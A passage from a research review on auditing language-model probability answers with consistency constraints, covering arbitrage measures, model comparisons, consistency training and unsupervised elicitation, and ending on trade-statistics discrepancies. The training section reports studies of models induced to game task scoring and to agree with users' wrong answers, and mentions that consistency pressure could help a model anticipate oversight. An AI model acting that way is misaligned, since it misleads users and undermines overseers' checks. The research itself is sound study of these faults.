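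The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single probability. In the example, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, each 0.0111 away from the stated figure. The bettor can't do better because, if these coherent probabilities were the true ones, every ticket would be mispriced by at most 0.0111. Bets with a total stake of 1 would then gain at most 0.0111 on average, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit. The minimax theorem, a standard result in optimisation, shows that some set of bets always reaches this limit.

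Zero profit means that the answers satisfy every law of probability that applies to them. No further test of the same answers could then find an inconsistency, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. A list of separate checks can miss one, as happened when the three candidates with a 50% chance each passed every check on pairs. Even with zero profit, the probabilities can still be badly wrong.

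### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the previous 60 daily returns of a stock, without naming the stock, and asked about the next day. They used 100 stock-date pairs. The four ranges in the table above can form 14 events, one for each combination that includes at least one range but not all four. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users.

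| | Lowest | Highest | Pairs of models with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arbitrage profit | 0.0021 | 0.1994 | 101 of 105 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 | 32 of 105 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent model and Mistral Small 3.2 the least, with a hundredfold difference between them. The Brier scores differed much less, perhaps because daily stock returns are so hard to predict that even a good forecaster can't score much better than a mediocre one. The rankings by consistency and by Brier score were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

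The repair theorem implies that the two measures must be linked to some degree. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one probability in each set of 14 by about 0.2 on average. Least-squares repair would therefore cut the total squared error by at least 0.2² = 0.04, or about 0.003 per question. That is a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst Brier scores, and the true reduction could be larger. Memory may also contribute to the link, because some of the models' training data extends past the dates in the test, and a model that remembered the actual returns would be both accurate and consistent.

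The measure also works for questions that nobody can grade yet. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, its mean arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

### What makes the answers less consistent

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced more inconsistency. Adding questions to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. The linked sets included every part of at least one event, so to be consistent, the answers for those parts had to add up to the answer for the whole. The other sets always left out some of the parts. Linking raised the mean profit by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. Decomposed oversight relies on such links, because the answers to the parts have to combine into an answer to the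 whole.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of these notes significantly increased inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold. Two of the notes that increased it most were an expression of optimism and a remark that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%".

A constraint can expose this kind of influence because a pull towards one number affects an event and its opposite alike. Suppose a remark moves every answer a tenth of the way towards some figure, and the answers would otherwise be coherent. The totals, which should be 100%, become:

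| Pull towards | An event and its opposite | The four ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 104% | 118% |
| 50% | 100% | 110% |
| 25% | 95% | 100% |

Detecting a bias towards equal shares, like the one found in people, requires both sums, because equal shares are 50% for two options and 25% for four.

Additional relevant information didn't always make the model's answers more consistent. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but instructing it to count the returns in each range itself made its answers less consistent. Adding the company's name and a news headline also increased inconsistency.

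Random variation between runs was not the main cause. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of questions, so averaging the runs helped only a little. This consistency doesn't establish bias, since a model's repeated answers can be too high on some questions and too low on others.

### When different models answer the parts

In decomposed oversight, a different model may answer each part. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example involving the largest stock-market debut by a US AI start-up in 2026. Four models each saw one sector and estimated the chance that the debut would come from it. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 250%.

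Kotawala tested this on 1,876 sets of linked questions with four models. He first adjusted each model's answers so that every model was coherent on its own, then took the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of the sets where exactly one outcome had to happen, and in 33% of the sets that asked about two events and their conjunction. These percentages count even tiny incoherences, so the size of the incoherence matters more. For the exactly-one sets, the average distance to the nearest coherent answers was 0.118, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. With a panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average fell to 0.072, although 98% of the sets were still at least slightly incoherent.

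Differences between the models explain only part of the inconsistency. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four runs of a single model, the residuals were still 22% to 60% as large. They also persisted with random sampling turned off.

An overseer could avoid these residuals by having every model answer every question and averaging the results, since an average of coherent sets of answers is coherent. But this would multiply the number of answers by the number of models, which dividing the work was meant to avoid.

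### When the model can see the constraint

When Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the inconsistency fell to about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced it, but pairing events that had weaker logical links made the answers less consistent than asking about each event alone.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about politics, technology and other news. They asked three models about 30 sets of related events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude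 that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but don't carry a shared set of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

Showing the constraint to several models that each answer one part is less effective. Kotawala asked each model to judge one outcome, either on its own or alongside the full list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must total 100%, and the other models' earlier answers. With this added information, the average distance from coherence in 20 sets fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but it stayed above zero in every set. One likely reason is that each model has to adjust its answer without knowing how much the others will change theirs.

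An auditor can't tell from the near-perfect consistency of joint answers whether seeing all the questions led the model to reason more carefully and produce better probabilities, or only to make the numbers add up. In the earlier transport example, the answers were 30, 30, 25 and 25, and the correct shares were 20, 20, 30 and 30. A model answering jointly could bring the total to 100 by keeping the first three answers and cutting the last to 15. The residual would fall from 10 to zero, but the total squared error would rise from 250 to 450. The repair theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the nearest coherent answers and the model can give any coherent ones.

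To use a constraint as a test, an auditor should therefore ask the questions in separate sessions and keep the constraint out of the prompts. Similarly, coherence predicted people's accuracy better when they judged related statements far apart. The auditor can ask the questions together afterwards to get a usable set of answers, and keep both sets.

Separate questioning also has a drawback if the deployed system always answers the questions together, because a residual from separate sessions may come from missing context that the system would have in normal use. The residual still proves that some of the separate answers were wrong, but the joint answers may not share the error.

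### Whether consistent models are better forecasters

The 0.91 rank correlation suggests that auditors could use consistency to predict accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already tested this idea on events whose outcomes they knew but the models didn't. They used eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, with different prompts, and turned the original questions into sets of linked questions for ten consistency checks.

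Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure is based on a different kind of bookmaker, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Probabilities of 50% and 60% miss that total by 10 points, and so do 89% and 1%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs the same score, while the arbitrage measure gives about 0.010 to the first pair and 0.057 to the second.

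The table shows how strongly inconsistency on each check correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
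| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
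| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did best on both sets of questions, while the correlation for negation, the simplest check, changed sign between them. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because there were few forecasters. With a dozen forecasters, for example, an observed correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87.

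Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It also passes "consequence", "and-or", "and" and "or", so it fails only three of the ten checks, which are "but" and the two conditional checks. The simpler conditional check requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. That product is 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the highest correlations with accuracy. The sample is small, but this suggests choosing constraints that vague answers can't satisfy.

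Paleka and colleagues also caution that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so neither has to cause the other. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for the prediction-market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. An auditor could therefore have predicted a good part of the ranking from an unrelated exam. The researchers also built a system, ArbitrageForecaster, to make a model more consistent on selected checks, but it didn't reliably improve the model's accuracy.

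The link between consistency and accuracy can also disappear when errors come from shared misconceptions. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The study found little or no correlation between giving the same answer to paraphrased questions and being right. A model that has learned a popular myth can repeat it however the tester words the question.

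### Judging a particular answer

A correlation across models helps an auditor choose between models, but auditors of decomposed work usually want to know whether the specific answers they are checking are biased. The correlation can't settle that, because a model that ranks first for consistency can still be wrong on every question about one subject.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves what inconsistency can show about calibration. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Inconsistent answers can be calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a model gives "rain" 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones, but always gives "no rain" 50%. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but they add up to 150% on rainy days and 50% on dry ones.

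The average total in this example is 100%, so the excesses and shortfalls cancel. If the average were 119%, at least one of the two sets of answers would be biased. An auditor who wants evidence of bias should therefore average the residuals with their signs. Measures that average only the size of the residuals, including the mean arbitrage profit, can be large even when every answer is calibrated.

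Kato also proves that the auditor can't tell which question's answers contain the error. For any single question whose answer is uncertain, some pattern of outcomes fits everything the auditor has seen and makes the answers to that question perfectly calibrated, with all the error in the answers to the other questions. Asking more related questions doesn't help unless the auditor can assume something about how accurate the answers to those questions are.

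Detection works better. Kato's method calculates a lower bound on the average calibration error over a set of questions, without using any correct answers. A bound of zero would not show that a predictor is well calibrated. In a test of four predictors on two datasets, the bounds ranged from 2.9 to 19.4 percentage points for seven of the eight combinations, and the eighth didn't pass the pilot stage.

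Other researchers have tried to flag individual errors by running a model repeatedly on the same task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models that work through tasks in several steps. When a model's runs on a task followed at most two different routes, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Hard tasks may explain much of this gap, since they cause both variation and mistakes. Among easy tasks, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

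Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal an error that it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts. They tested a detector that treats variation between attempts as a sign of error, and measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one. It did so 82% to 92% of the time for errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time for repeated errors, which is about the same as guessing or worse. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones, so a larger share of their errors were ones the detector couldn't reliably detect.

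A second model can help catch errors that one model makes repeatedly. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B also repeated that error on only 9.6% of them. But these are older models, and the evidence on model panels suggests that more accurate models share more of their errors.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether models apply a concept the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for benchmark scores. Like the forecasting results, this finding comes from comparing models, but it points the opposite way, so auditors shouldn't assume that consistency predicts accuracy in a new field.

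Kotawala comes closest to testing whether a residual can flag particular sets of answers. The test used 1,770 sets with known outcomes and a bettor who divided money in proportion to the models' probabilities. In the quarter of sets with the largest residuals, the bettor would typically have earned about 25% more by using repaired probabilities. The gain was about 13% in the next quarter and zero in the other two. An alarm set at a distance of 0.15 flagged a quarter of the sets, including 91% of those where the bettor lost the most by not repairing the probabilities.

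This shows that a large residual identifies sets worth repairing, but the result follows partly from how loss is defined. Repair leaves coherent answers unchanged, so a set without a residual counts as having no loss even if all its probabilities are wrong. The gain also fell to less than 1% when the bettor used a rule that itself corrected the inconsistency. Kotawala recommends reporting residuals alongside ordinary accuracy measures, which require known outcomes.

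## Experiments that repair language models or train them for consistency

When a model's answers break a constraint, a developer can revise the answers or train the model to give consistent ones. Researchers have found that both methods make models more consistent. It is less clear whether they make models more accurate, or what an auditor can still learn from a residual after they are used.

### Adjusting one forecast against related ones

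Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which uses their arbitrage measure to repair inconsistent forecasts. For each question, the system writes related questions and asks a model to forecast each one. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's forecasts, and returns the one for the original question. If the model gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%, the system returns about 97% for the event. Least-squares repair would return 94%, because it gives no extra weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

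The total logarithmic score over the related questions must improve by at least the bettor's guaranteed profit. As with least-squares repair, this guarantee applies only to the set as a whole, so the one figure the system returns can still get worse.

The output can also remain inconsistent. Suppose the model forecasts 50%, 60% and 70% for three wordings of one question. For the first wording, the system compares the first two forecasts and returns about 55%. For the second, it compares the last two and returns about 65%. The system can repeat the process on its own output, but if each check compares a pair, four rounds take 16 forecasts from the model for each final answer.

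Paleka and colleagues tested up to four rounds of adjustment with GPT-4o mini on the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. The system became more consistent on the checks it adjusted for, most of all on negation. Its accuracy and its consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. The runs were preliminary and covered few checks.

### Revising forecasts by reading the reasoning

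In the earlier example of two inconsistent election forecasts, the constraint gave no reason to change one more than the other. Yuan and colleagues looked for a reason in the text that accompanies each forecast. Their method has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the target: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. With the target, a group has about seven questions on average.
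2. GPT-5.1 searches the web, forecasts each question separately and writes down its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the forecasts and reasons in the group and revises each forecast.

The researchers trained the smaller model to minimise

0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × inconsistency + 0.34 × squared distance from the original forecasts

The first term covers only the target questions, whose outcomes they knew. The other two also cover the generated questions.

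The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. Training used questions that resolved before March 2026, and the test used 1,587 questions released between May and July. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% drop. Inconsistency fell by 82.5% for chains, 88.9% for opposites and 90.2% for sets of alternatives.

The table compares this method with simpler ones and with versions of it that lack one component. All figures are changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. "Wrong totals" combines opposites and sets of alternatives.

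| Method | Brier score | Wrong totals | Chains out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| No consistency term in training | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
| No reasoning texts | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |
| GPT-5.1 as the reader, without training | −5.8% | −18.3% | −2.2% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
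| Least-squares repair | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every constraint | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The training used ground truth in the form of resolved outcomes, and the consistency constraints may not have contributed to the gain in accuracy at all. The model was just as accurate without the consistency term, and nearly as accurate when it never saw a related question. The differences in Brier score between these versions and the full method could easily be due to chance.

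The reasoning texts mattered much more. Without them, the improvement was about the same as for least-squares repair, which uses neither the texts nor the outcomes. The contribution of the outcomes is less clear. GPT-5.1 improved the forecasts by 5.8% using only the texts. The full method did better than GPT-5.1, but that lead could be due to chance, as could its lead over the average of ten runs.

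The generated questions may also have limited how much repair could help. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.176 on the opposites, compared with 0.152 on the targets. Least-squares repair weights both forecasts equally, so it mixes a better forecast with a worse one.

There is some evidence that training for accuracy improves consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on forecasting outcomes. The model's arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell, although the training didn't target them.

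### Proposals to use consistency as a training signal

Training on consistency is attractive for questions whose outcomes nobody will learn. Andrews proposes having a model answer synthetic questions and penalising it by the arbitrage profit someone could make against its answers. This requires no labels or human feedback. A similar penalty could apply to preferences. For example, a model might choose groceries at many different prices, and the penalty would measure how far its choices are from fitting any single ranking of the options.

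Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the broader argument that developers should score groups of answers as well as single ones. A model that adopts its users' opinions may seem reasonable in every conversation, and the problem appears only when someone compares conversations. They suggest maximising

ordinary training objective + λ × consistency score

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that this is practical because judging whether two answers fit together is easier than writing the correct answers, so language models can do the judging.

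Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that ordinary training can itself cause inconsistency. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it 30%. A model that predicts the text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. More data won't change this, because both figures correctly predict what the writers would say. Removing the gap requires a training objective that compares answers across wordings.

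None of these proposals relies on consistency alone. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 80% and its opposite 60%. Training could remove the 40-point residual by lowering the true claim to 40%, which would leave the model consistent but favoring the false claim.

| Outcome of training | Claim | Opposite | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Both answers move to the nearest coherent pair | 60% | 40% | 0.16 |
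| Only the wrong answer moves | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Both answers become vague | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Only the right answer moves | 40% | 60% | 0.36 |
| The model becomes certain and wrong | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The repair theorem guarantees an improvement only for the nearest coherent pair. A penalty on the residual is zero for every coherent pair in the table, so training can end at any of them.

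Dragonevskiy observed this kind of failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. All the runs trained it on facts with known answers. Four also penalised the profit a bettor could make from inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its opposite, or for the same claim in two question formats. The penalty nearly eliminated inconsistency between a claim and its opposite, but two of the four runs lost accuracy and did no better than chance on questions that required combining two comparisons. In one form of collapse, every probability settled at 50%. In another, the probabilities became extreme and were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

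The next experiment added an anchor, which scored the probabilities in these pairs against the truth wherever it was known. The table shows averages over ten runs, with inconsistency measured as guaranteed profit.

| | Untrained model | Trained on facts only | With anchor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency, claim and opposite | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Inconsistency, two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
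| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on combined comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs stayed stable. With the anchor but no penalty, inconsistency between a claim and its opposite fell only to 0.118, and inconsistency between formats didn't fall. The penalty therefore made the model more consistent, but nearly all the gain in accuracy came from training on known facts. The small differences between the last two columns are within the variation between runs.

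### When a model becomes coherent and wrong

The main objection to consistency training is that it can strengthen a consistent error. Dragonevskiy concedes that no bettor could profit from a coherent flat-earther. Andrews likewise notes that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and aims. Andrews recommends using the penalties for measurement and as a supplement to other training.

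The most direct evidence comes from Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. Some methods choose among the model's own answers or have it revise them. Two others, which the table calls output matching and activation matching, train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it does to the same prompt without it. These methods enforce agreement rather than a law of probability, but the same question applies to them.

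| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Change with output matching | Change with activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

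Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of consistency training depends on how stable the faulty behaviour is. Their models exploited scoring flaws in many different ways, so the training tended to remove that behaviour. The models that agreed with wrong answers used much the same words each time, and the training made them more likely to do it.

Something other than consistency may have caused the improvements. When Africa and Mani trained models on single answers the models had generated, without any consistency step, the models exploited scoring flaws less often in 70% of runs and agreed with wrong answers about as often as before. The effect of consistency training also depended on earlier training. It increased agreement with wrong answers by 19.8 points in base Llama 3.1 models but had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 models already trained to follow instructions. The researchers induced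 all these faults deliberately, so faults that arise naturally may respond differently.

A constraint also doesn't determine which side of a contradiction should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for training a model so that its stated rules predict its behaviour. If a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but it complies, training can either make it refuse or relax the rule to allow compliance. Both changes make the model consistent, but only the first makes it safer.

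Pres and colleagues accept that training for consistency can produce empty answers that never contradict each other. They propose combining it with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain when the constraints cover a wide range of questions. But they acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, and that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it anticipate oversight.

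These remedies depend on the other training signal. If that signal comes from people who prefer agreement, it won't correct a model that agrees too much. When Africa and Mani replaced the consistency methods with an external model that scored answers, they saw the same pattern, including more agreement with users' wrong answers.

### Consistency as a signal of what a model knows

Another reply to the objection is that a model may already know many correct answers, and that consistency can help to find them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trace this approach to Burns and colleagues, who introduced Contrast-Consistent Search in 2022. The method examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It presents each claim once with the answer "yes" and once with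 "no", then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability that the answer is correct. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for "yes" and "no", the probe minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The two probabilities should sum to 1, and the first term is the squared difference between their sum and 1. The second term rules out the uninformative solution of assigning 50% to both. On ten datasets, the method was more accurate than asking the model directly.

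Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every claim doesn't change the loss, so the loss can't show which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Canavan and colleagues choose the direction that better separates true claims from false ones, which requires some correct labels. Error rates estimated from agreement have the same ambiguity.

Properties other than truth also satisfy the constraint. If the prompt mentions a character who believes the claim, that character agrees with exactly one of the two answers, so a probe for the character's opinion scores as well on the loss as a probe for the truth. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can find such a feature instead of the truth.

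Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for consistent labels rather than a pattern in the activations. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each possible set of labels the score

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. The constraints are simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct. They prevent solutions like labelling every answer "true", which would make the labels easy to predict.

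The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the model's most likely label given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

Llama 3 models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at recognising true answers and correct maths solutions. They did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels at judging which reply was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

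In another test, the task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The method was right about 80% of the time. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, even though their labels satisfied the consistency constraint perfectly. The method's labels were also coherent, so its advantage must have come from what the pretrained model had learned about writing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as how likely a model's answers are, taken together, under the pretrained model. Many sets of answers may fit a few correct labels, and coherence favours the most likely set. Coherence in this sense includes a great deal of information about the world, unlike the laws of probability, which contain none. The paper also describes the full training process as semi-supervised, because labels enter at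 another stage.

The approach fails when nothing leads the model to favour the intended concept. Wen and colleagues asked it to pick the better of two poems without telling it that "better" meant mentioning the sun, and the method's accuracy was no higher than chance.

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods under three conditions that are likely in real oversight. (They replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with a cheaper method of similar accuracy.)

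- Another feature stands out more than truth. When the researchers added a character's opinion to maths problems, performance fell. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.
- Nearly all the examples belong to one class. In one test, 99% or 100% of the command sequences available for training were safe, and the methods had to recognise malicious ones.
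- Some questions have no definite answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements to see whether the methods would be confident only about the maths.

No method performed reliably under any of these conditions. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly. The second condition resembles searching transcripts for rare rule-breaking. The researchers didn't let the methods use the true share of malicious examples, though an auditor could estimate it from a random sample.

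### What an audit can detect after training

After training, a residual above zero still proves an error, but a small residual is weaker evidence of accuracy, because training may have reduced it without correcting the answers.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the versions with and without the consistency term were about equally accurate, but the version without it had about three and a half times as much remaining error in its totals. An auditor who ranked the two by this residual would see a large difference between versions that were almost equally accurate. Any link between consistency and accuracy that researchers measured in ordinary models may therefore not hold for models trained on the same constraints.

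One safeguard is to hold some constraints out of training and use them only for auditing. ArbitrageForecaster improved on the checks it adjusted for but not reliably on others, so an auditor using held-out checks would have rightly suspected that its forecasts were no better overall.

Held-out constraints can also mislead an auditor, because training for consistency can improve a model's results on them without adding knowledge. Dragonevskiy trained models only on pairs of answers, then tested them on transitivity, which requires A to be higher than C if A is higher than B and B is higher than C. Inconsistency on transitivity fell in all ten runs, from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015 on average, compared with 0.020 in models trained on facts alone. Yet the consistency-trained models were no more accurate than the facts-only models.

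The effect doesn't spread equally to every new check. In the earlier four-run experiment, inconsistency on claims joined by "and" stayed at the original model's level. In a test on another model, Phi-3.5-mini, Dragonevskiy replaced the negation phrase used in training with a new one. Inconsistency was about 700 times higher with the new phrase, at 0.0052, but still far below the 0.126 of a model trained without the penalty. Testing with new wording can therefore reveal some inconsistency that training has hidden.

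Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalise to relations it didn't include. That would make models more reliable, but it would also leave auditors with fewer independent checks. To find out whether a held-out constraint still works, an auditor needs to verify some of the trained model's answers and test whether larger residuals still go with more errors.

Auditors should also check whether a model has become too confident. Even before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had almost no inconsistency on Dragonevskiy's main measure, but it was nearly certain about most answers. Claims about invented people or objects can reveal overconfidence, because there is often no evidence either way and the model should then give a probability near 50%.

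Another option is to search for new breaches instead of using a fixed list. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary generate the checks that a model is most likely to fail. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a small network wasn't told which pairs had a real logical link, but it learned to place 75% of its bets on them, up from about 50% at the start. If a developer also uses the search for training, however, the breaches it finds can no longer serve as a held-out test.

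Constraints that depend on new facts are harder to defeat through training. A model can learn that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must total 100%, but it can't learn in advance what rate of rule-breaking next month's random audit will find. If the auditor collects the model's labels before revealing that rate, the model can match it only by estimating the overall rate well or by luck. The auditor still needs to verify some of the labels, because errors can cancel out and leave the overall rate correct.

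## Records of institutions that audit separate estimates against a known whole

Some institutions have checked separate estimates against a known whole for decades. Their records show whether a breached constraint has helped anyone find a real bias, and how much extra information they needed to trace the cause. International trade and investment statistics are the clearest example.

### A world in surplus with itself

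Each country's statisticians compile a current account, which records what residents receive from the rest of the world and what they pay to it. One country's receipt is another's payment, so accurate balances must add up to zero across all countries. *Large Current Account Discrepancies are Persistent at the Global Level*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) data brief by Gavrilovic, Gweder and colleagues (2025), reports that recorded receipts exceeded recorded payments by almost $500 billion in 2024.

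The current account has four components, and each must also sum to zero across all countries, so the auditor has four residuals instead of one. Services account for most of the surplus and goods for some of it. Primary income, which covers wages and investment income, has a discrepancy in the opposite direction. The errors in the components therefore add up to more than $500 billion, and an auditor who saw only the total would underestimate them.

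Over the past 20 years, the discrepancy in goods has been fairly stable, while those in services and primary income have grown substantially. The discrepancy in secondary income, which includes aid and money that migrants send home, reached 6.8% of total transactions in 2013 but has fallen markedly since 2016.

Gavrilovic and colleagues list misclassification, missing flows and differences in how countries record the same transaction as possible causes. Misclassification could explain part of the pattern. If one country records a payment as the sale of a service and the other records it as investment income, services show a surplus and primary income shows an equal deficit, leaving the overall total unchanged.

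Statisticians can narrow the search by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. In this invented example, three countries trade only with each other.

| Trade | Seller's record | Buyer's record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A to C | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| B to A | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| B to C | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| C to A | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| C to B | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| World | 215 | 205 | +10 |

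The last row shows only that someone made an error. The second row shows that the error is in the figures for A's sales to C, but not whether A's figure is too high or C's is too low. With 190 countries, one world total can be broken down into 190 × 189 = 35,910 such comparisons.

These comparisons can also reveal errors that don't show up in the world total. Suppose A sends goods worth 10 to C through a port in B. If A records a sale to B and C records a purchase from A, the world total balances. But A's recorded sales to B are 10 higher than B's recorded purchases from A, and A's recorded sales to C are 10 lower than C's recorded purchases from A.

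When two countries' figures disagree, their statisticians have to go back to the customs forms or company surveys behind them to find out which is wrong. They may find that both offices followed their own rules correctly, and that the figures differ because, for example, one included freight costs and the other didn't. If both countries' records omit a transaction or get it wrong by the same amount, comparing them won't reveal the error.

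The IMF checks the discrepancies every year and works with countries to find the causes. The world total has worked well for detecting errors, since a sum of $500 billion proves that some of the figures are wrong, but it has not led to a full correction.

### Wealth that nobody reported owning

A second constraint applies to what countries own and owe. If a foreign investor holds a company's shares, the company's country records a liability and the investor's country should record an asset. Summed across all countries, these entries should cancel, except for the gold that central banks hold, which is nobody's liability. The world's net position should therefore be slightly positive, but Gavrilovic and colleagues put it at −$7.5 trillion in 2024.

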